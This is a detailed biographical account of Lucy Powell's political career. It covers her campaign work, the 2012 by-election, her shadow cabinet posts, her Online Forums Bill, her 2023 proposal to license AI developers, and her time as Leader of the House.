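# Lucy Powell: Political Career

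## From party organiser to the shadow cabinet, 1997 to 2021

As of December 2026, Lucy Powell is the Member of Parliament (MP) for Manchester Central, Deputy Leader of the Labour Party and Secretary of State for Education. She entered the House of Commons at a by-election on 15 November 2012 and has sat there continually since, according to UK Parliament's *Lucy Powell*. Party members and affiliated supporters elected her deputy leader in October 2025. Andy Burnham made her education secretary when he formed his first cabinet as prime minister. The government's page *The Rt Hon Lucy Powell MP* dates her appointment to 20 July 2026.

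Labour was in opposition for Powell's first eleven and a half years in Parliament. The leader of an opposition party appoints a shadow cabinet of senior MPs, who each follow a government department, question its minister and explain what their party would do instead. Junior shadow ministers work under them on narrower subjects. All of them sit on the front bench and have to defend the party's agreed line. Backbenchers have more freedom to disagree, bring in their own bills and join select committees, the cross-party groups that examine the government's work. Powell has left the front bench twice, once by resigning and once because the prime minister dismissed her.

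Labour MPs also divide loosely by outlook. The left wing, which held the leadership under Jeremy Corbyn from 2015 to 2020, wants more public ownership and higher public spending. The centrists, whom others in the party often call the right, favour the approach of Tony Blair, prime minister from 1997 to 2007, and are more comfortable with markets. The soft left lies between the two, and commentators usually place Powell there. In *Lucy Powell*, an interview for the New Statesman magazine, Eaton (2025) called her the soft left's candidate for deputy leader. Asked about her own position, she said "I hate these isms" and that inequality drove her. Her label has depended partly on who was leading the party. During the Corbyn years, a Prospect magazine profile of the Labour MP Angela Rayner placed Powell on the right.

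### Campaign work, 1997 to 2012

Powell grew up in Manchester and joined Labour on her fifteenth birthday, as soon as the rules allowed. She first worked for the party at Millbank Tower, its London headquarters, during the 1997 general election campaign. She then spent two years working for the MP Beverley Hughes, according to *Who is Lucy Powell?*, Chantler-Hicks's 2026 profile in the education newspaper Schools Week.

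She then worked for Britain in Europe, a pressure group that campaigned for Britain to join the euro and accept the proposed European Union (EU) constitution. She started in public relations, became head of regional campaigning and later succeeded Simon Buckby as campaign director. The cross-party work put her alongside the Conservative Chris Patten, the Liberal Democrats Nick Clegg and Danny Alexander, and the former Labour leader Neil Kinnock. The group closed in June 2005, after French and Dutch voters had rejected the constitution in referendums.

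From there she went to NESTA, the National Endowment for Science, Technology and the Arts, a public body that supported innovation. She first worked in public affairs, then set up and managed its Manchester Innovation Fund, a joint project with local authorities, universities and businesses.

She was still at NESTA when she first stood for Parliament. Labour members in Manchester Withington, in the south of the city, selected her in April 2007. *PPC Profile* (2009), published by LabourList, a news site that covers the party, records 168 votes for Powell and 85 for her three rivals together. (PPC stands for prospective parliamentary candidate.) In the profile, she named three things she wanted in Labour's next manifesto: a stronger commitment on climate change and renewable energy, training for jobs in new industries, and an expansion of Sure Start, the Labour government's programme for families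 with young children. Four years later, her first front-bench post covered the same subject as Sure Start.

John Leech, the Liberal Democrat MP for Withington, kept his seat at the May 2010 general election. Powell came second with 40.5% of the vote.

Labour lost power at the same election and needed a new leader. Powell managed Ed Miliband's leadership campaign from May until he won in September, then worked in his office until April 2012, first as acting chief of staff and later as deputy chief of staff. Eaton noted thirteen years later that some of her more factional opponents still held her connection to Miliband against her.

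### The Manchester Central by-election

Manchester Central became vacant because its Labour MP, Tony Lloyd, gave up the seat to stand for election as Greater Manchester's first police and crime commissioner. Labour had held the constituency since its creation in 1974, so the contest for the party's nomination mattered most. Labour announced a shortlist of eight in March 2012, and Powell won the selection on 16 April.

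The next month, the satirical magazine Private Eye alleged that the party had dropped the favourite, Afzal Khan, from the shortlist to give Powell the seat. Khan had been a city councillor since 2000 and was a former lord mayor. His absence from the shortlist is on record, but the magazine inferred the motive, which was easy to do because of Powell's job in the leader's office.

Jonathan Schofield pressed her on the same point shortly before polling day in *The big interview Lucy Powell*, for the Manchester online magazine Confidentials. He suggested that Labour must really love her to have given her such a safe seat. Powell replied that she had lost once and took nothing for granted. She called herself an "egg-breaker" and said she had not got where she was by toeing the party line. Schofield, unconvinced, asked her to name one issue on which she had disagreed with Manchester's Labour council.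 She said she had changed things behind the scenes before they came to light, but gave no example.

On 15 November she won 11,507 of the 16,648 votes, or 69.1%; Lloyd had won 52.7% in 2010. Her majority over the Liberal Democrat, Marc Ramsbottom, was 9,936. The Conservative candidate received 754 votes and lost his deposit.

Turnout was 18.2%, the lowest at a parliamentary by-election since the Second World War, as Politics.co.uk's *Lucy Powell* notes. Roughly one registered voter in eight had voted for the new MP. In the interview with Confidentials, Powell had already argued that few people voted in the constituency because the city centre had many students and short-term residents, and some flat owners who voted where they had their main home. She said turnout in its traditional communities was reasonable. This may well explain why the seat had one of the lowest turnouts in the country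 at the 2010 general election, but not why turnout then fell by 28.5 percentage points in two and a half years. A more likely cause is that the by-election was held in November and there was little doubt about who would win. Holding the first police commissioner elections on the same day evidently did little to raise turnout.

Powell made her first speech in the Commons on 28 November, in a debate on jobs and social security. Parallel Parliament's *Lucy Powell*, a compilation of parliamentary records, shows that she served on the Transport Committee from 26 November 2012 to 4 November 2013.

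### Vice-chair of the 2015 election campaign

Miliband gave her a front-bench job within a year of her arrival in Parliament. She became a shadow education minister on 7 October 2013, according to *Lucy Powell* on TheyWorkForYou, a website that tracks the work of MPs. Her brief was childcare and early years. On 5 November 2014 she joined the shadow cabinet as shadow minister for the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government.

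Miliband made her vice-chair of Labour's general election campaign in the same reshuffle. This was the larger part of the promotion because it put her in charge of running the campaign day to day, as Confidentials' *Miliband promotes Manchester MP Lucy Powell* reported. She said she would "unblock the system" so that the organisation served its candidates, front bench and leader.

Shortly before polling day in May 2015, Miliband unveiled a large stone slab engraved with Labour's election pledges, which journalists soon named the "EdStone". Powell's best-known contribution to the campaign was an unplanned remark she made while defending it in an interview. She said nobody was suggesting that carving the pledges in stone meant "he is absolutely not going to break them or anything like that". Critics took this as an admission that Labour might break its promises. Powell said they had quoted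 her out of context.

The full sentence partly supports her, because she was denying that anyone had presented the stone as a guarantee, not predicting that Miliband would break his word. But the slab was meant to persuade voters that the pledges were permanent, and Powell, who was running the campaign, had just told them that it did not prove this.

She was also responsible for Miliband's interview with the comedian Russell Brand, which commentators described as a public relations blunder. After the election, the columnist Tanya Gold called Powell "discredited" in The Sunday Times.

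Labour lost a net 26 seats, and the Conservatives won an overall majority. "I bear my share of responsibility in this," Powell said. She later called the result "crushing and gutting" (quoted by Chantler-Hicks). By 2025 she put more weight on the circumstances, telling Eaton that it "was always going to be a difficult election for anyone to win" and that history might be kinder to Miliband.

It is hard to say how much of the defeat was due to the campaign. Labour lost 40 seats in Scotland and made a net gain of 14 elsewhere. A stone slab unveiled in the last days of the contest can hardly explain losses on that scale in one nation, but the campaign she ran also won far too few seats in England and Wales to make up for them.

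### Shadow education secretary, and the break with Corbyn

In the leadership election that followed, Powell nominated Andy Burnham. Corbyn won and appointed her shadow education secretary in place of Tristram Hunt. TheyWorkForYou lists her in the post from 14 September 2015 to 26 June 2016.

The main argument in English schools policy at the time was about who should oversee schools. Powell wanted local authorities to oversee both academies, which are state-funded schools outside council control, and free schools, which are new schools set up on a similar basis. Supporters of the model hold that head teachers do better when councils leave them alone. Powell also said she would "fiercely contest" any attempt to revive grammar schools, the state secondaries that select pupils by exam. When she returned to education in 2026, this time as the minister, she told the teachers' magazine Tes that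 she was "agnostic" about school structures (*Powell*, 2026).

She held the shadow post for nine months. On 23 June 2016 the country voted to leave the EU, against the advice of most Labour MPs, many of whom blamed Corbyn for a half-hearted campaign to stay. Powell resigned three days later, along with dozens of front-bench colleagues. In her letter to Corbyn, quoted by Politics.co.uk, she said she had found him "a decent, principled and kind colleague" but that his position was "untenable". She wrote that he could not command the support of the shadow cabinet, Labour's MPs or the country, and that, with a general election possibly close, she had no confidence that he could unite the party or lead an effective opposition. That summer she backed Owen Smith's leadership challenge, which Corbyn defeated in September.

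In the June 2017 election, Labour did far better than Powell had expected. Television footage shows her gasping at the exit poll, which pointed to a hung parliament. "We did get it wrong on Jeremy Corbyn," she said the next day, adding that she was "really glad" of it. Her share of the vote in her constituency rose to 77.4%.

Her retraction was unusually direct, but it covered only what she had written a year earlier about Corbyn's appeal to voters, which she had misjudged. Her other complaint, that he had lost the support of his own MPs, was true when she made it and did not depend on the election result. She did not return to his front bench.

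### On the back benches, 2016 to 2020

Powell kept up her interest in schools through the Education Committee. UK Parliament lists her as a member from 11 September 2017 to 6 November 2019, when Parliament dissolved for another general election, and again from 2 March to 11 May 2020. In September 2018 she introduced a bill to make the people who run certain online forums responsible for what appears there, but it did not become law.

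Powell, a former director of Britain in Europe, campaigned to remain in the EU. After the referendum she argued for a compromise called "Common Market 2.0", under which Britain would leave the EU but stay close to its single market and customs rules. Parliament did not adopt it. In 2025 she told Eaton that "as a democrat" she opposed rejoining.

### Business and housing under Starmer

Corbyn stood down after Labour's heavy defeat in December 2019, and Powell supported Keir Starmer in the contest to replace him. Starmer brought her back to the front bench as shadow minister for business and consumers, a post that TheyWorkForYou dates from 10 April 2020. It was outside the shadow cabinet and junior to the post she had resigned from four years earlier. She held it for thirteen months.

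Starmer promoted Powell to shadow housing secretary in the reshuffle of 9 May 2021. Building safety was one of the most urgent problems in the brief. After the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people, inspections found dangerous cladding on many other blocks of flats. Leaseholders, who own their flats for a fixed term but not the building itself, faced large repair bills and often could not sell. Powell had campaigned on the issue from the back benches, and the Labour Party's biography of her, *Lucy Powell*, describes her as "a leading voice in building safety and leasehold reform".

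Powell told Labour's annual conference that autumn that a Labour government would build more council and social housing and create a Building Works Agency to oversee building safety. It would also change the rules on compulsory purchase, which lets public authorities buy land without the owner's consent, so that councils could acquire sites for development. She said that housing policy should put affordability and security ahead of a home's value as an investment.

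Some critics on the left doubted she was the right person to make that case. In 2021 she was among 115 MPs identified as landlords. She objected on social media: "I have a lodger. I'm not a landlord." Nick Bano, a housing lawyer, replied in the socialist magazine Jacobin that the distinction made no legal difference to the issue, because lodgers lack basic protections too. He thought she had missed how collecting rent in a housing crisis might conflict with an MP's duties.

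Powell had less than seven months to develop the housing plans. On 29 November 2021, Starmer reshuffled his team again and moved her to the digital, culture, media and sport brief.

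## Shadow digital and culture secretary, and the proposal to license AI developers, 2021 to 2023

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) covered broadcasting, the arts, gambling, data protection and the rules for technology companies. Powell had already tried to change the law in part of this brief with a backbench bill in September 2018 on online groups that outsiders could not find. The objections to it came up again when Parliament considered the much larger question of regulating the platforms.

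### The Online Forums Bill

Facebook then allowed "secret" groups, which people joined by invitation and could not find through searches. Some had tens of thousands of members. Sharp recounts in *Discussing the Online Forums Bill on Sky News* that Powell told the Commons about one such group, on autism, that advised parents to give their children bleach enemas. She told Elizabeth Bates of PoliticsHome that some of her early thinking came from the Manchester Arena attack of May 2017. Local police had been frustrated by how little they could access of the online conversations that preceded the attack.

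Her bill would have made it a crime for a group's administrator to leave illegal content up after someone had reported it, or when the administrator should reasonably have known about it. The Society for Computers and Law's *Online Forums Bill published in advance of 2nd reading* (2018) gives the definition of illegal content as anything "a reasonable person considers involves a breach of the criminal law". Administrators could also have had to share the damages with the post's author. Platforms would have had to publish the name and size of each large group, with the threshold set at 500 members.

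Supporters of Powell's bill ranged from Labour's David Lammy and Jess Phillips to the Conservative Jacob Rees-Mogg, a frequent target of online threats. In *Lucy Powell's bill is the wrong way to tackle online hate*, the writer Jamie Bartlett called the plan unworkable. He pointed out that most groups are harmless and are run by hobbyists, who would take on a newspaper editor's legal duties without the staff or training. He wanted Parliament to press Facebook instead, by fining it if it failed to remove reported illegal content within 24 hours, as in Germany.

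The definition of illegal content strengthens his point. Volunteers must guess what a reasonable person would consider criminal and risk prosecution if they guess wrong, so they will delete anything doubtful.

Bartlett thought the publication rule was worse, because a group's name alone can endanger its members. One of his invented examples was "Saudis for LGBT Rights". Powell replied that nobody would publish the members' names, which does not answer his objection. She was also not always clear about how far she wanted to go. She told Bates that the bill called for "a banning of secret groups", but its published terms only exposed them.

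Index on Censorship's *"Scattergun" approach to addressing online content risks damaging freedom of expression* (2018) added that existing law already covered harassment and incitement, and that laws against hateful speech often hurt the minorities they are meant to protect. It wrongly said the bill would make social media companies liable for posts, when Powell had aimed it at the people running online groups.

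None of these arguments decided the bill's fate. Powell had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher ten minutes to make a case but no further debating time. Such bills have little chance unless the government supports them or no MP objects, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Media Service Providers (Civil Liability and Oversight)* (2018). Powell's bill was due a second reading on 23 November 2018 but never got past its first, and it fell when the session ended, according to Parallel Parliament's *Online Forums Bill 2017-19*. By then the digital minister, Margot James, had contacted her about a government white paper on internet safety. The white paper came out in April 2019 and put the main duty on the platforms, much as Bartlett had suggested.

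### Online safety, Channel 4 and the BBC

That white paper led to the Online Safety Bill, which occupied Powell for most of her time in the DCMS post. The bill required platforms to deal with illegal material and protect children, and made Ofcom, the communications regulator, responsible for enforcement. Labour supported its principles from the start. "There has been a wild west online for too long," Powell said in her second-reading speech on the *Online Safety Bill* (2022).

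The main dispute was over material that is legal but harmful to adults, such as posts encouraging eating disorders. An early version of the bill would have required the largest platforms to say how they would treat such material. Ministers removed those duties in late 2022 because they feared companies would delete lawful speech to be safe. In her speech of 5 December 2022, Powell said the changes would take the bill "a massive step backwards". She still wanted the bill to go to the House of Lords quickly. It became law in October 2023 without the duties she had defended.

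By then she had moved some way from her own 2018 bill. In November 2022 she said she was less interested in the person who posts about suicide than in the algorithms that encourage others to see it. Her position on encryption was less clear. The Online Safety Bill could have required companies to scan private messages before encrypting them, and her office declined to tell Computer Weekly where Labour stood. Seven months later she said only that Parliament should "proceed with caution".

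Powell also opposed the sale of Channel 4, which is owned by the state but funded by advertising. Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, announced in April 2022 that the government would sell Channel 4 so that the broadcaster could raise money to compete with streaming services. Powell called the sale "cultural vandalism" and said it would lead to job losses in the north of England. Michelle Donelan, who succeeded Dorries, abandoned the sale in January 2023. The two changes of prime minister in between probably did more to save Channel 4 than Labour's opposition did.

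In January 2022 Dorries froze the BBC licence fee, which households pay to watch live television, at £159 for two years. This became a substantial real-terms cut when inflation rose sharply. Powell accused ministers of attacking the BBC because they disliked its journalism, but the freeze lasted the full two years. The fee rose to £169.50 in April 2024.

In March 2023 the BBC took the football presenter Gary Lineker off air after he criticised the government's asylum policy on Twitter. Powell brought a minister, Julia Lopez, to the Commons to answer for it. Powell said the BBC had given in to a "Tory cancel campaign" and that the affair sounded "more like Putin's Russia". Lopez said the government had no say in the BBC's editorial or staffing decisions. Powell asked what contact ministers had had with BBC executives, but offered no proof that the government had interfered. She had a stronger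 case against the BBC's chair, Richard Sharp, who had become involved in Boris Johnson's personal finances before Johnson gave him the job. Powell had asked for the investigation into his appointment, and he resigned in April after it found that he had broken the rules.

### The case for clear rules

Powell called her wider programme "a new settlement", the theme of her 2022 conference speech, *Labour demands a new settlement for the digital age*. She made the economic case for it on 1 November 2022 at the UK Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting of officials, companies and campaigners. She argued that Britain's lack of digital regulation was holding back innovation because companies could not compete properly without knowing "the rules of the game". Computer Weekly's *Shadow digital secretary outlines Labour's tech priorities* reported that Labour was still working out the legislation.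 Her most concrete proposal was a compulsory, industry-wide discount tariff for broadband, since 97% of eligible low-income families were not receiving the voluntary ones.

Investors like certainty, and common rules stop dominant companies from setting terms for everyone else. Both claims are plausible, but they do not always support the same law. A demanding rule can be clear and still suit the largest companies best, because they can most easily afford to comply. This became a problem for Powell when she proposed licensing AI developers.

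Rishi Sunak split DCMS in February 2023 and gave its digital work to a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Starmer did not reorganise his team to match, so Powell now shadowed two cabinet ministers.

Opening for Labour in the Budget debate on 20 March, Powell said that Britain had invented the silicon chip "but not silicon valley". The government had just announced new money for AI research, including a supercomputer, which she said would have only a tenth of the capacity that a single American company already had. She also complained that Britain still had no semiconductor strategy and that its new companies did not grow large enough to compete abroad. In August 2024 Labour's new government, with Powell in the cabinet, shelved an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, then revived the project the following year.

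In her April speech on the second reading of the *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill*, Powell said two of its changes would weaken people's protection. Data protection law gave people a qualified right not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by a computer, for instance on a loan or a job application. The bill would have allowed such decisions much more widely, with safeguards afterwards. It would also have given companies new grounds to refuse people's requests to see the data held about them.

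She was especially concerned about algorithms at work. Employers were already using them to allocate holidays, assign roles and rate performance, and a low rating could lead to dismissal. Workers who did not know about the algorithm could not challenge the result. She also argued that a law built around individual privacy missed harms to whole groups, such as when facial recognition misidentifies black people more often because its makers trained it mostly on white faces.

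Labour nonetheless shared the bill's aims, and Powell welcomed easier data sharing between public services. The bill fell at the 2024 election. The Labour government's data act of 2025 also relaxed the rules on automated decisions, so her objection was no longer party policy.

### A licence to build

In early June 2023, about six weeks after the data bill speech, Powell went further and told the Guardian that developers should not be able to work on advanced AI tools without a licence. She was referring to large language models, the systems trained on vast amounts of text that underlie products such as ChatGPT. Fox News quoted her from the interview as being concerned about the "lack of any regulation of the large language models" that companies then apply across many other tools. She wanted rules on how developers build, manage and control these models.

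Powell wanted the regulator to start with AI developers because only they know what went into their models. For example, an employer might buy software that sorts job applications using another firm's model. If that model has absorbed a bias from its training data, the employer cannot see the bias and may not be able to correct it. The same bias may appear in hundreds of other products. Powell told Tech Monitor, a technology business publication, that there was "no accountability or auditing or understanding of how those models are built".

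Powell preferred licensing developers to banning particular uses of AI, as the European Union was doing with some facial recognition. She listed the dangers as "bias, discrimination, surveillance", and told Tech Monitor that checks before release could also help with copyright violations. The fear that AI might escape human control, which Matt Clifford, a government adviser, raised on the day her interview appeared, was not central to her case. Licensing developers deals with only some of the harms she named. It could force a company to document its data and test for bias, but it would not stop an employer from using a well-tested model to watch staff all day.

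A body at arm's length from ministers would issue the licences. Powell compared it with the bodies that oversee medicines and nuclear power. She did not say how large a model would have to be before it needed a licence, what tests a developer would have to pass, or what would happen to anyone who built a model without permission. She also left open whether the rule would apply to models already on the market. Pressed on the BBC radio programme The World at One, she said, "I don't have all the answers to that regulatory framework." She added that she would quickly bring together a group of people to draft some of it.

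The Sunak government had taken nearly the opposite approach in its white paper of March 2023, which set out five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. It proposed no new regulator or legislation. PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks* reports that some politicians and industry figures criticised this choice. Under the plan, the data protection regulator would look at a system that handled personal data, and the medicines regulator at one that diagnosed patients. A company that built a general model and sold access to it might fall partly under several regulators, with none responsible for all of its work. Powell's complaint that ministers were "leaving it to individual regulators" was fair on that point.

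By mid-June, however, Sunak had already announced an international summit on AI safety, and the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had agreed to give British researchers early access to their models. The companies' agreement was voluntary, whereas a licensing body could refuse them a licence.

### Medicines and nuclear sites

Powell named the two industries together, but Britain licenses them in quite different ways.

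A company with a new medicine first tests it in the laboratory and usually on animals. It then needs approval from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and a research ethics committee before it can test the drug on people. Trials normally start with a small group, to check safety and dosage, and end with a large one, to measure whether the drug works. The company sends the MHRA the results and details of how it makes the drug. Assessors weigh the benefits against the risks for a stated group of patients, often with advice from the independent Commission on Human Medicines. If they are satisfied, the MHRA grants a marketing authorisation, which allows the company to sell the medicine for that use. The MHRA keeps collecting reports of side effects and can withdraw the authorisation.

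A nuclear power station needs its main permission much earlier. Nobody may install or operate a reactor without a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The applicant must show that the site is suitable, that the organisation is competent to run it, and that it has a credible case for the plant's safety. The licence's standard conditions apply throughout construction, operation and dismantling, but the ONR can still withhold consent for each major stage until it has seen more evidence. The company also needs planning consent and environmental permits from other authorities.

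A licence "in order to build these models" is therefore much closer to the nuclear system, because a regulator would assess the developer before the product exists and supervise the developer afterwards. But Powell also spoke to Tech Monitor about scrutinising models before release, which is more like approving a medicine.

Engineers can calculate much of how a reactor will behave before they build it, but developers of large language models often learn what a model can do only after training it. A regulator deciding before training could therefore check a developer's data, security and testing plans, but not the finished model. Approval before sale avoids this problem but is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because the MHRA approves a drug for a particular condition, while one office may use the model to draft letters and another to screen job applicants.

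The medicines approach also suits AI better because of where models are built. A reactor that supplies British homes is usually in Britain, but developers trained most of the leading models of 2023 in the United States. A British licence to build would therefore not have covered the system behind ChatGPT, whereas a rule on what companies may sell in Britain would have. Powell might have wanted both a licence for domestic developers and an approval for every large model on the British market, but she never said so.

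### Critics and colleagues

Isabel Hardman, a political journalist at the conservative magazine The Spectator, thought Powell did not know enough about AI to accuse Sunak of being out of date. Her article, which also appeared in The Spectator Australia as *Labour's AI attack strategy comes unstuck* (2023), emphasised the World at One interview. Asked there whether she had tried ChatGPT, Powell had said that it refused to write jokes about the Conservative Party. Hardman conceded that most MPs knew no more about AI than Powell did. She complained more broadly that Labour kept promising to do things better than the government without showing how.

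The missing threshold mattered because, depending on where Powell set it, the licence might have applied to a handful of multinationals or to every university laboratory that trained its own model. Still, it would be unreasonable to expect a finished statute from an opposition spokesperson two months after the white paper.

Hetan Shah, chief executive of the British Academy, told Tech Monitor that both parties' ideas on AI were more "signals of intent" than worked-out policies. He did not think the white paper was so bad, and worried more that regulators lacked the money to carry it out.

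Large AI companies were open to licensing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recommended it to the United States Senate in May for the most capable models. Their support had a drawback for Powell, who had promised to reduce the power of the technology giants, because a costly licence could protect them from smaller rivals. An industry source raised a similar concern with Dawood later in the year, in the New Statesman article *Will Labour grasp the opportunities of new technology?* The source said that Labour frontbenchers had discussed licensing, but that it would need a "tiered approach" so that small businesses did not lose out.

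Tech Monitor reported that party insiders accused Powell of "freelancing" on AI, a brief that several frontbenchers could claim while Starmer's team did not match the new government departments. A week after her interview, Starmer gave her considerable support. He told London Tech Week that AI needed an "overarching regulatory framework" that covered foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other companies build. Morrison (2023), in *Keir Starmer wants to "speed up" pace of AI regulation*, thought this framework could include licensing, but he quotes nothing from Starmer that commits Labour to it.

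Chi Onwurah, the shadow science minister, spoke the day after Starmer. In *Chi Onwurah's Speech at OpenUK's Honours Event June 2023*, she praised Powell's new settlement and said that well-targeted regulation helps growth, but she did not mention licences.

### AI at work, and the September reshuffle

Powell's argument was strongest on AI's effect on jobs. In June she told Tech Monitor that AI threatened low-paid jobs in call centres, processing and distribution, often in towns that had taken up this work after losing their factories. In July she told an audience from the AI industry that the country had to choose who would benefit. Technology could enrich people who already had wealth and power, "leaving communities behind, as happened with deindustrialisation", or the government could direct it to the public good.

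Tech Monitor, which saw the speech in advance, reported that she wanted companies to design technology with workers' safety in mind, including technology used for surveillance, performance management or "hiring and firing". A new body, Skills England, would bring employers and government together to improve training. This plan was more developed than her proposal on workplace technology. She did not say what new rights workers would have against unfair algorithms, although she had identified the problem precisely in her data bill speech.

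She also called the Online Safety Bill an example of "how not to do digital regulation" because of its delays and changes of direction. It was still not law five years after her own bill on online forums. This was an awkward example for her to use while proposing that Parliament regulate AI, which was developing even faster.

Labour had promised a policy paper on digital technology for May, but in June Powell was still saying it would come by the end of the summer. She had not finished the work when Starmer reshuffled his team on 4 September 2023 to match the government's departments. He made her shadow Leader of the House of Commons and gave the technology brief to Peter Kyle. In October, Sifted's *UK's Labour has a plan for British startups* (2023) still described AI as the biggest open question in the party's technology policy.

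Kyle soon narrowed the proposal to developers of "frontier" AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, who would have to report on their work, test for safety and keep their systems secure. Labour's 2024 manifesto pledged binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. Both plans kept Powell's focus on the companies that build the models, but neither required them to have a licence.

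## Shadow Leader and Leader of the House of Commons, 2023 to 2025

The Leader of the House of Commons is the cabinet minister who manages the government's business there. Every Thursday the Leader announces what MPs will debate over the next week or two, then answers their questions, usually for an hour or more. The questions can be about almost anything, because any MP can use one to ask for a debate. The Leader also chairs the cabinet committee that decides which bills are ready for Parliament, and speaks for the government on MPs' conduct and working practices.

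As Leader of the House, Powell had to speak for the government in the Commons and for the Commons in the cabinet. She called this "a funny job" in her evidence for the Procedure Committee's *Work of the Leader of the House* (2024). Committees of MPs can recommend changes to the rules of the House, but little happens until the Leader puts forward a motion.

Powell shadowed the Leader of the House, the Conservative Penny Mordaunt, for ten months from September 2023 and faced her each Thursday. In May 2024 the House debated a plan to keep MPs away from Parliament if they were under investigation for serious violent or sexual offences. Hansard's *Risk-based Exclusion* (2024), the official record of the debate, shows that Powell called the plan "the bare minimum". The government wanted to exclude only MPs whom the police had charged, but the House voted by 170 to 169 to act from the point of arrest.

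### The Gaza ceasefire vote

The Scottish National Party (SNP) could choose the subject for debate on three days in each parliamentary session, and on 21 February 2024 it used one to call for an immediate ceasefire in Gaza. This was awkward for Labour, because 56 of its MPs had defied Starmer to vote for a ceasefire in November. By February Labour also wanted an immediate ceasefire, but its text put more weight on both sides having to stop fighting and on a route to a Palestinian state, and left out the SNP's accusation that Israel was collectively punishing the Palestinians.

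Under the usual rules, MPs would not have voted on Labour's text, because once ministers move an amendment to an opposition party's motion, nobody else can move one. The House votes on the original motion and then, if that fails, on the government's version. Labour MPs who wanted a ceasefire would have had to vote with the SNP or abstain.

The Speaker, Sir Lindsay Hoyle, who chairs debates and selects amendments, selected both Labour's amendment and the government's. MPs would vote on Labour's first. If it failed, they would vote on the SNP's original words, and if those failed, on the government's amendment. Hoyle cited a precedent for an opposition spokesperson moving an amendment so early, but conceded that the government had not tabled one on that occasion (Hansard, *Ceasefire in Gaza*, 2024). According to the Labour MP Valerie Vaz, he had also gone against the advice of the Clerk of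 the House, its senior procedural adviser (*Ceasefire in Gaza*).

All three parties would get a vote only if Labour's amendment lost, which seemed likely while the Conservatives had a majority. Then Mordaunt announced that the government would take no further part. With nobody opposing it, Labour's text replaced the SNP's and passed without a recorded vote. *Gaza Ceasefire votes and voting records* (2024), by the civic technology charity mySociety, points out that this was the opposite of what Hoyle had intended. The Abu Dhabi newspaper The National (2024) reported that SNP members and some Conservatives walked out. Hoyle apologised to the House that evening.

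Powell had defended Hoyle while Conservative MPs shouted. "Last time I looked, those on the Government Benches had a majority," she said, according to Hansard. If ministers disliked Labour's amendment they could vote it down, and she suggested that they had withdrawn because they lacked the numbers. She may well have been right, as the Conservative MP Pauline Latham later explained that the government had not been confident of reaching a vote on its own amendment. Under Hoyle's plan, the government would have missed that vote only if Labour's text or the SNP's had passed first, and a united Conservative party could have defeated both.

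This answered the Conservatives but not the SNP, which had used one of its few opposition days and never got a vote on its own motion. The next morning Powell told MPs that "no one could have foreseen" what happened (Hansard, *Business of the House*, 2024). That was fair about the government's withdrawal, but the order of votes Hoyle had announced made it clear that the SNP would lose its vote if Labour's amendment passed.

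Mordaunt accused Labour of damaging the Speaker's office for the sake of a "weak and fickle leader". The SNP (2024) alleged that Starmer and Hoyle had colluded, and quoted the BBC journalist Nicholas Watt, who reported that Labour had let Hoyle know he might lose its support when he next stood for Speaker. Starmer denied making any threat and said he had only urged Hoyle to allow the broadest possible debate. Hoyle said he had been worried about MPs' safety. Powell also raised the threats MPs faced, and asked Mordaunt whether the police should be much tougher on protests outside MPs' homes.

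### Second jobs and a new committee

Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024, although Powell's share of the vote in Manchester Central fell from 70.4% to 50.8%. Starmer made her Leader of the House the next day. She helped to prepare the King's Speech of 17 July, in which the King set out the government's plans for the coming session, including 39 bills.

On 25 July she brought forward two motions on how the Commons works. The first tightened the rules on paid advice. MPs can have second jobs, but they could not take money for advising clients on how to lobby Parliament, with exemptions for advice on public policy and current affairs and for general advice on how Parliament works. Powell said these exemptions could act as loopholes, according to Hansard's *Code of Conduct and Modernisation Committee* (2024). MPs agreed without a vote to remove both, as Byline Times' *Outside the system*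 (2024) reported, and the change took effect on 25 October.

The change was narrow, and an MP could still earn money as a broadcaster, a barrister or a company director. When the Green MP Ellie Chowns gave the example of an MP running a financial company headquartered in a tax haven, Powell said the motion was only "a first step". In a September memorandum to the Modernisation Committee, she suggested it look next at paid media work, journalism and speeches.

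The House had placed no further restrictions on MPs' second jobs by the time Powell left office. The question passed to the Standards Committee, and in June 2026 her successor was still setting out what the government would like to ban (Campbell (2026), in *Correspondence from Rt Hon Sir Alan Campbell MP, Leader of the House*). "These are fine words, but where is the action?" Unlock Democracy asked in *Our letter on MPs' second jobs*.

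Her other motion set up the Modernisation Committee to consider reforms to procedures, standards and working practices. Labour governments had run similar committees between 1997 and 2010. This one had nine Labour members, three Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, according to *The Modernisation Committee*, an explainer by Dan Howes for the Institute for Government, a think tank. The party whips chose the members, and Powell was the chair.

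The smaller parties objected that they had no seats on the committee. Lee Anderson of Reform UK said his party had won over four million votes, more than another party that would be well represented. Powell replied that committee places depended on how many MPs a party had. She added that one extra member could hardly speak for Reform, the Greens and the SNP together. She promised to consult the smaller parties instead, and by December the committee had held three sessions with them. They could raise problems with the committee but had no vote on its recommendations.

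MPs also worried that a cabinet minister in the chair would let the government dominate. Powell expected the opposite problem, telling the Procedure Committee that she would probably have to convince the government to act. She had seen good reports come to nothing in the last Parliament because no Leader had acted on them. She wanted the new committee to hold her to account for bringing reforms forward, although she was also its chair.

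### Proxy votes and access to Parliament

MPs normally have to vote in person, but the House already let new parents and MPs who had suffered a miscarriage ask a colleague to vote for them by proxy. In autumn 2024 Powell extended proxy voting to cover fertility treatment and complications in pregnancy. MPs who ask for a proxy on these grounds get one for seven months without submitting medical evidence, and the change was permanent from the start. A separate scheme for serious long-term illness or injury remained temporary, and Powell left its review to the Procedure Committee.

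She also started announcing recess dates for the whole year so that MPs and their staff could plan. Sir Christopher Chope, a Conservative traditionalist, called this one of her "first wins". In July 2025 she asked the House to approve new rules on the outside interests that MPs' staff must register (Hansard, 2025).

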